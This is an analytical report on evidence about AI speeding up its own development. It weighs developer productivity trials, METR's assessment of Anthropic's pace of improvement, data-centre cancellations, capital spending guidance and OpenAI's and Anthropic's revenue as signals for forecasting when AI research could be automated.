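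*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. That supports METR's suspicion that AI would have sped up the missing tasks the most. But the largest estimated speed-up for any developer was 25%, well below the very high figures that some developers reported.

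Developer productivity trials get less reliable as AI gets more useful, because the people and tasks with the most to gain are the first to drop out. A repeat today that found no gain would be poor evidence of a slowdown.

### A trial in which everyone uses AI

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model) run faster. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months after Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's progress in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

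Participants could all use AI and could not choose the task. The figure also compares two AI models, so the uplift over working without AI should be higher if Opus 4.6 itself helped.

However, this was a pilot with one task, and the task suits AI because running time is easy to measure and an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. Much research is not like that, and in Hong's tests on real work even the newest models fell short. Counting only active human time may also overstate the newer model's advantage if it spends longer working alone, since in a real project somebody still has to wait for the result.

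### More code without more software

Even a real gain in coding may not lead to more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms using records from January 2021 to March 2026 from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the paper compares the change in output at firms that had just adopted it with the change at firms that had not. This comparison assumes that output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

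AI assistants, which suggest code while a person works, had small effects. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with some independence, raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of submissions for review by 23%. The number of completed tasks and projects rose only slightly. The increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates for agents rule out one above 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain.

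The extra code piled up at review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision.

The 30% figure averages over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so it understates the gain for keen users. The data also end three months before the release of Fable 5. This bottleneck may slow AI companies less, because they can run a rough experiment without polishing its code first, and they can use AI to review code. But if AI review misses the errors that AI coding introduces, those errors will later cause failed or misleading experiments.

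### From faster coding to faster research

Researchers do much besides coding. They read, decide what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. If coding takes up a share f of their time and AI makes it s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the researcher becomes 1.6 times as fast overall. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's speed.

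People can get around this limit by changing how they work, for example by coding and testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one is best. In a 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that something like this has happened at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If other work had taken half their time and the mix of tasks could not change, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output.

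Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Chen and Stratton's firms give reason to doubt that assumption. A commenter on Kwa's note says it could also fail if a team can test more product ideas for less money but finds good ones only about as often as before.

Experiments also need computing power, and extra labour can only partly replace it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that to double the overall pace of progress, researchers would have to find better methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is more than two because only some progress comes from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. The rest comes from using more computing power to train models, and if that keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to make up the whole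 difference. The estimate follows if better methods supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress.

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra's simple model gives them equal weight:

speed of finding methods = √(labour × experimental computing power)

If computing power for experiments stays on trend, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to discover new methods at two to three times the current rate. Methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubled pace today takes an uplift in labour of about 10x.

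Labour uplift therefore produces a much smaller speedup in overall progress. Under the same model, METR's 1.8x uplift would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, instead of starting from developer productivity. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

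The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

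METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, as Lorica reports, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. On Cotra's model, researchers would have to work roughly four to six times as fast to reach that pace, before allowing for methods getting harder to find.

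Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also include the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement that there is no obvious bottleneck.

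Mowshowitz also concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic's earlier private figures give the assessment some support. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

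Speeding up AI research still falls some way short of automating it. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### How far to trust researchers' own estimates

Anthropic's staff report a speedup large enough to explain the whole acceleration. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped up their own work, and the figure reached 12x in October 2026. Cotra notes that this is close to the 10x her model requires.

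Self-reported productivity multipliers at the company were already high a year earlier. In November 2025, frequent users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. In a comment wunan shared on LessWrong, METR's Hjalmar Wijk suspected these figures were inflated.

The 2025 trial is a good reason to be suspicious of self-reported speedups. Developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the 12x estimate to 8x, which would still be enormous. But the trial cannot show how large the error is for people who direct many agents at once, and their error could easily be larger.

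Poor surveys can make AI seem either closer to automating research or further from it. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in February to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in its May survey. Speed is how much less time a task takes, while value is what the person, their team or their managers would find useful. A researcher who makes five charts in the time one used to take is five times as fast at making charts, but the extra four add little value if the project needed only one.

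Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then became less comfortable with them. He cites his own review of METR's report, which took him eight hours and which he thinks would have taken a full working week without AI. He might have called that a 5x uplift if asked, although the review was one burst of work and not typical of his job. He also suspects that people give larger answers when asked for a multiple, since few who say 12x would say they had become 1,100% more productive.

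His main test is to ask what researchers would give up to keep their AI. By his calculation, if AI made everyone seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose it. The figure fits a rule in which making everyone s times as fast is worth having s² times as many people, because adding people to a team helps less than speeding up the people already there. Under that rule, with a sevenfold speedup, 1/49 of the researchers, or about 2%, would be worth as much as all of them without AI.

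OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, Tadepalli calculates an uplift of about 1.3x.

The survey is useful because it asks about a trade-off, but it has limits. GPT-5.2 was already a strong model when it came out in December 2025, so the answers leave out whatever uplift it gave. This omission matters less for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025. The researchers also work at OpenAI, where progress may not have sped up as much, and they may be reluctant to say they would trade away most of their colleagues.

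Cotra's model shows what each figure would mean for overall progress if computing power stayed on trend.

| Labour uplift | Where it comes from | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Tadepalli's reading of OpenAI's survey | About 1.1x |
| 1.8x | METR's pilot, Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | About 1.2x |
| 7x | The figure Tadepalli tested and rejected | 1.8x to 2.1x |
| 12x | Anthropic staff in October 2026 | 2.2x to 2.6x |

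These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding new methods. Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, gives a speedup of about 1.6x for an uplift of 7x. AI labour can be the main explanation for a doubled pace only if the uplift is several times larger than any trial has measured. No trial has yet measured Anthropic's researchers working with its internal models, so an uplift that large would not contradict the trials.

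### Other explanations for the faster pace

Tadepalli's alternative explanation is computing power for experiments. He observes that although METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, it did not rule out experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24 times, with no help from AI. Anthropic would also have had good reason to increase it, because each additional chip is worth more when researchers become more productive.

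This is a serious objection to the 80% figure. If experimental compute did double relative to its trend, then on Cotra's model AI would have to make researchers about three to four and a half times as fast to double the overall pace, rather than six to nine times as fast. The objection doesn't cast doubt on the acceleration itself, and AI would still be partly and indirectly responsible for it if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive.

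He also points to Google DeepMind, which he had stopped counting as a leading developer. Its newest Gemini models have largely caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He argues that if AI uplift decided who was ahead, Google should have fallen further behind, because its internal models were weaker. This is modest evidence, because Google could have caught up in other ways, such as by using its large supply of chips, and may still be behind on unreleased models.

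In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he doubts that the acceleration will sustain itself. He calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each step of progress takes 20% more work than the last, and the AI that results from each step speeds up research by 4%. Each step then takes about 15% longer than the one before. To keep the steps from getting longer, each would have to speed up research by 20%, five times as much.

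Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration when he wrote in September. METR's assessment weakens that part of his case, but one doubling does not show that the loop can sustain itself. In Cotra's own model, uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She expects it will, because better models should speed up research more, while Naam expects diminishing returns to outweigh that effect. A further rise in the pace during 2027 without a matching rise in computing power would support Cotra's view.

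### A result that would count against early automation

In 2025 a trial could test whether AI helped developers at all. A more useful trial now would compare the newest model with the best one from a year earlier, so that no participant has to give up AI. Teams of AI researchers would spend several weeks on the same open-ended project with a fixed amount of computing power, and judges would assess the results without knowing which model each team had.

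The table uses invented probabilities for a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2029.

| Trial result in late 2027 | Chance if no SAR by the end of 2029 | Chance if there is one | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers are no faster with AI in a repeat of the 2025 trial | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 44% |
| On a short task with a clear goal, the newest model gives under 1.2x over last year's | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 29% |
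| On the long, open-ended project, it gives no gain over last year's | 40% | 8% | 5 | 17% |

The first result would be weak evidence because of the selection problems that spoiled METR's second trial. The third would be the strongest evidence because a SAR has to choose and interpret its own experiments, and a year without improvement at that would be hard to reconcile with a SAR arriving two years later.

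The trial would have to be large enough to distinguish no gain from a large one. The interval for the ten returning developers in METR's second trial ran from 0.92x to 1.61x, which includes both a small loss and a large gain. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as much data. Before starting, the organisers should decide the largest uplift they would still consider disappointing, and lengthen a timeline only if the whole interval falls below it.

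Such a trial might find little uplift even though models kept improving at twice the old pace. The most likely explanation would then be Tadepalli's, that companies were running many more experiments. Research could keep accelerating only while companies could keep buying chips for it at an unusual rate, so a forecast for a SAR would depend much more on their spending.

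## Reading data-centre cancellations and spending guidance

If AI research can keep accelerating only while companies buy chips unusually fast, a fall in their spending would be a good reason to expect longer timelines. Reports of cancelled data centres and lower spending forecasts are common but easy to misread. The best-known reports, about Microsoft in early 2025, came shortly before a large rise in its spending.

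### What binds a company and what does not

Large companies tell investors each quarter how much they expect to spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. This spending is called capital expenditure (capex), and the forecast is called guidance. Guidance is not binding, and companies can revise it every quarter.

Spending guidance can also fall when investment plans have not changed. In April 2026, Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in the calendar year, and in July it lowered the figure to $175 billion. On the July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) explained that it now expected its buildings to last 25 years instead of 15. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life usually counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count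 as operating leases, which it excludes from capex.

By October, Microsoft's capex guidance was about $170 billion. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft expects capex to grow faster in the first half of calendar 2027, partly because the late capacity will arrive then, according to *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* (金融界, 2026). Of the $20 billion drop in guidance, $15 billion came from an accounting change, and most of the rest seems to be delayed spending.

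Before it leases a data centre, a company often signs a letter of intent or a similar preliminary agreement, which it can usually drop at little cost, whereas a signed lease is much harder to get out of. By the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres (techstock01, *Microsoft*). These leases start between July 2026 and June 2033, and those that begin after December do not appear in this year's capex.

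Companies can adjust chip purchases more easily than leases, so the largest part of Microsoft's capex is also one of the quickest to cut. About two thirds of its capex in the June quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that these have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed.

| Commitment | How easily a company can drop it | Rough time until it supplies computing power |
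|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance | Freely, at the next quarterly results | Months for chips, years for buildings |
| Letter of intent | Usually at little cost | Two years or more |
| Signed lease | With difficulty, unless another tenant takes over | From months to about seven years |
| Power supply | A place in the queue for the grid is cheap to give up, a long contract to buy power is not | From a year to a decade |
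| Chip order | Future orders easily, existing ones less so | Months, if a building with power is ready |
| Contract to rent computing power | Depends on the exit terms | From days to several years |

Exit terms in computing contracts vary a lot, even for the same customer. Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that power. It also has a $45 billion deal with Nscale, a newer company that rents out AI chips, but can leave if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the Nscale terms in a digest of press reports on the building boom.

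### Microsoft in 2025

On 21 February 2025, analysts at the US brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data-centre capacity, which the industry measures by the power a site needs. Microsoft had also let agreements on more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of larger sites expire and had stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). The analysts initially guessed that Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed, but they stressed that this was only their interpretation.

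Investors were already nervous because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that it claimed could rival American ones. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, which supply electrical equipment, fell. Microsoft responded that it might adjust its plans in some areas but still intended to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year to June. In a second note on 24 February, TD Cowen attributed the pullback to OpenAI's move towards other partners such as Oracle, and described the overall effect on demand for third-party data centres as neutral.

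The 200 megawatts of cancelled leases were about 1% of Microsoft's total leased power, which Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* estimates at around 20 gigawatts.

A month later TD Cowen reported a much larger figure. Babu and Lamba (2025), in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, wrote that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling 2 gigawatts over six months. The analysts, quoted in Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*, were more precise. They said Microsoft had walked away from 2 gigawatts of leases it had not yet signed, and had separately deferred or cancelled some existing ones. The six months included the period that the February note covered, so the evidence in the two notes partly overlaps.

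TD Cowen thought the main cause was Microsoft's decision not to support additional training for OpenAI, but it still believed that Microsoft had more capacity than its current demand forecast required. Google took over the capacity outside the United States, and Meta took over the rest. Shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom nevertheless fell by about 5%, while Microsoft's fell by about 1%. In April, Microsoft confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects", including one in Ohio (Fortune, 2025).

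Six months later Microsoft was short of capacity. It had forecast capex of $30 billion for July to September 2025 but spent $34.9 billion, and it planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% within the fiscal year. Directions on Microsoft (2025) quotes Hood's explanation: "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts Microsoft's capex for the year to June 2026 at more than $145 billion. In March 2026, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft was taking over a Texas project that OpenAI did not want.

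TD Cowen may well have been right that Microsoft had more capacity than its own forecast required, but if so, the forecast was too low. For AI timelines, total computing power matters more than which company rents it, and the March reports noted near the end that Google and Meta wanted the space.

### Causes other than falling demand

Many projects fail because of their location. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation or delay of $130 billion of US projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts halted investment in the third quarter at an estimated $64 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, so the lower one does not show that the problem is shrinking. Parekh reports that more than 1,000 American communities have tried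 to restrict AI infrastructure this year, and that some regulators refuse to connect projects to the grid unless they supply their own power.

Other projects were never likely to go ahead. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the US data-centre pipeline is credible. If that is right, developers will drop most of the pipeline even during a boom. A high number of cancellations then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it would occur whether or not demand was falling.

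Microsoft's withdrawals in the autumn of 2026 had several causes. 证券时报's *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial newspaper, lists them:

- Microsoft dropped a deal worth about $3 billion with Nscale at Loughton in England, because delays to the grid connection had pushed the expected power supply into the 2030s.
- It left a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia.
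- It decided against an expansion in Texas worth tens of billions of dollars, while keeping its existing contract there.
- It is letting a 2023 agreement to rent computing power from Oracle run out.

Microsoft has committed more than $80 billion to renting capacity from newer cloud companies, and some of its managers are unhappy with those companies' high prices and late deliveries.

Prices for older chips suggest that Microsoft's withdrawal from its Oracle deal does not reflect falling demand. *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites people familiar with the deal who said the older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Oracle said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price. Oracle has an interest in saying so, but old chips should be the first to lose value if customers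 need less computing power.

If demand fell, the capacity that companies dropped would stay empty, and chip rental prices and chip orders would decline. Several companies would also lower their spending guidance in the same quarter without changing their accounting. In October Microsoft still reported more demand than it could supply, and revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew by 48%.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that the four largest spenders will together spend less next year, and then one of them drops 2 gigawatts of pending leases. If that is 60% likely before a fall in spending and 40% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the chance rises to only 14%. Suppose instead that nobody takes over the capacity and rental prices drop too. If all three events together are 40% likely before a fall in spending and 4% likely otherwise, the chance rises from 10% to 53%.

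A cancellation can slow AI down even if weak demand didn't cause it, because a site without power cannot train models. Bengio and colleagues include energy among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. A reader therefore has to judge separately whether a cancellation is evidence of weak demand and whether it will reduce the supply of computing power.

### How much the boom depends on investors

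The four largest spenders have not cut back overall. For 2026, Amazon plans capex of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion Tom's Hardware (2026) gives for 2025.

They have also promised much more for later years. The four and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not a forecast of spending in the next few years.

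The same article reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capex exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. To keep building at this pace, they have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to remain positive in the fiscal year to June 2027.

Borrowing became harder in the autumn. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that companies sold $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. Analysts at Morgan Stanley called this a pause. They blamed heavy borrowing earlier in the year, political obstacles to construction and rising interest rates, according to *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* (高). Borrowing in the first nine months had already reached $466 billion, more than twice the total for 2025. The analysts also forecast that six large companies would spend about $1.4 trillion in 2027, well above the usual estimate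 of $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

Morgan Stanley's case for the largest companies is fairly strong, since as a group they hold more cash than debt. Their suppliers are financially weaker. Oracle's credit rating is one step above junk, and in September banks trying to sell an $18 billion loan for its New Mexico data centre faced prices of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Parekh describes similar trouble at CoreWeave, which signs leases of 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods. One of CoreWeave's bonds fell so far in October that it yielded more than 15%.

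A loss of confidence would therefore probably affect OpenAI before Amazon or Microsoft. Oracle and SB Energy are both building data centres for OpenAI. SB Energy, which is mostly owned by SoftBank, needs $174 billion of capital and has not yet completed a data centre. If such projects failed, the combined capex of the four largest spenders might hardly change, but one of the leading AI developers would have less computing power than planned. Stronger companies could take over the sites, as Google and Meta did in 2025, which would limit the effect on overall AI progress.

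Long leases offer limited protection against a wider panic. Companies would still have to pay for the buildings, so they would probably save money by filling them with chips more slowly.

### From less computing power to later dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much a slowdown in computing power would delay longer time horizons. Their model has two equations:

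Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's 50% time horizon and C is the computing power used for training. A is a multiplier that rises as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In the second equation, A rises faster when companies use more computing power for experiments (E). The constant λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

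If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental computing power grow together, both parts of A × C therefore grow in proportion to them. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and computing power each grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. With the two equations, that implies a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

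Here c is a constant. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

The rule holds only if F is a power law, so that each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same algorithms. A power law fitted the data fairly well, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If the calculation includes this levelling off, a slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

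For future spending, they used OpenAI's own projections to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

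These delay estimates assume that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone. In the main model, extra researchers, whether human or AI, do not make algorithms improve faster. An appendix adds the number of human staff, which has grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. Halving the growth of computing power would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, if AI researchers made the effective workforce grow fourfold a year, that halving would cut horizon growth by only about a third.

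Progress since the paper was published does not fit the simple rule well. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the rate assumed in the paper, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If the acceleration comes from AI's help with research, the model overestimates how much a spending cut would delay progress. But computing power still matters about as much as the model implies if Tadepalli is right that companies are running many more experiments.

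The 2033 date also looks too late. The best models can already do tasks that take a person about a working week. A one-month horizon is about four times as long, so reaching it would take two more doublings, or a little over seven months at the present pace. If METR's old and new tasks are comparable, AI could pass this milestone in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then mainly delay later milestones.

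### How large a cut would matter

Even the loss of 2 gigawatts is small at the industry's current scale. Microsoft alone added a gigawatt in the three months to June 2026, so 2 gigawatts is about six months of its growth at that rate.

Computing power keeps growing even if spending does not, because companies add new chips to the ones they already run, and each generation does more per dollar. Suppose capex has been growing by 80% a year and a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. The computing power added each year then grows about 2.5-fold annually, close to Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. The table applies Whitfill and colleagues' rule to different levels of spending in the next year, assuming companies retire no chips and research keeps the same share of them.

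| Capex in the next year | Total computing power after a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Up 80% | 2.5 times as much | 3.6 months |
| Up 30% | 2.1 times | 4.5 months |
| No change | 1.8 times | 5.4 months |
| Down 50% | 1.4 times | 9.4 months |

With no growth in spending, progress that would have taken a year would take about 18 months. If spending halved, it would take about two and a half years. The actual delays would probably be shorter if AI does a growing share of the research. Companies could also protect research by using chips for it that now serve customers, though they would lose revenue.

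Spending cuts would take time to affect models. If companies announced lower chip purchases with their results in early 2027, fewer chips would arrive from about the middle of the year, and the first models to be weaker as a result might come out in early 2028. Cancelling a lease today on a building due in 2029 could not affect models before then. Neither announcement should much change a forecast of an Automated Coder (AC) in 2027, but a sustained cut could matter a lot for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in the 2030s.

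A forecaster who wants a threshold could check whether the four companies' combined guidance for 2027, adjusted for accounting changes, falls below the 2026 total of about $740 billion, which would be a sharp break with the trend. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2032, and thinks guidance this low is 15% likely if TED-AI will not arrive by then and 5% likely if it will. The likelihood ratio of 3 would lower the forecast to 25%. The ratio should be smaller if the cut followed a jump in interest rates, which could force companies to save money whatever they thought of AI. It should be larger if Alphabet or Meta made a cut while borrowing was still cheap, because both develop their own models and can see how good the unreleased ones are.

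## Reading weak revenue and failed company projects

Companies can keep increasing their spending on AI only if customers pay for it, so weak sales can look like the first sign of a slowdown. On 4 December 2026, a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing helped push down technology shares. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% in a day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

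### Two routes from revenue to timelines

Revenue is a rough measure of what AI can do, because customers seldom keep paying for something useless. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic a combined total of almost $10 billion a month. Revenue also helps pay for the next generation of models.

Revenue is a lagging measure of AI ability. Customers keep finding uses for a model long after its release, so You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. Revenue grows both because models improve and because existing AI spreads to more users and tasks (diffusion), but only the improvement in models helps much in predicting when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive.

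Diffusion also tends to come in spurts. After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, then only threefold in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents may have set off a similar spurt in late 2025. If so, growth will slow once most early customers have signed up, and will speed up again only if AI crosses another threshold, such as automating office work outside coding.

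Weak revenue takes longer to affect AI development through funding. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present revenue, so Anthropic has to grow to pay for the capacity it has already ordered. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, but a source told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last almost three years, so one flat quarter is unlikely to affect the models it trains in 2027.

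### Why one company's sales can stall

A company's revenue depends on its share of the market as well as on the market's size:

revenue = total use of AI × average price × company's share

A company's revenue can stay flat in a booming market if its market share falls. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* cites market research in which OpenAI's share of business spending on AI fell from 50% to 27% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 24% to 40%. Total business spending on AI would have had to grow by 85% for OpenAI's sales to businesses to stay level.

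Price cuts can hide growth too. If a company halves its prices and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same although its models do twice the work. If a company lacks the computing power to meet demand, it raises prices or limits use, and its revenue stops growing because it has nothing more to sell.

Revenue can seem to fall because of accounting. In August 2026 the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $68 billion. In October it reported that the figure was approaching $50 billion, and the Nasdaq share index fell 1.25% that day. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, cites an insider's explanation that the first figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, and the second did not. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own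 cut, while Anthropic counts the full price.

OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest for people who track AI predictions, still listed the $20 billion difference as evidence of a gap between hype and sales.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

The December report is harder to discount. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. Anonymous sources gave these figures to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

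Most of the evidence points to a loss of market share. GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of spending by developers who pay by use, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and a new Google model was gaining customers. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending. That does not fit a shortage of computing power, in which customers would want to buy more than OpenAI could supply.

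Anthropic's annualised revenue, meanwhile, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Its actual revenue for July to September was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

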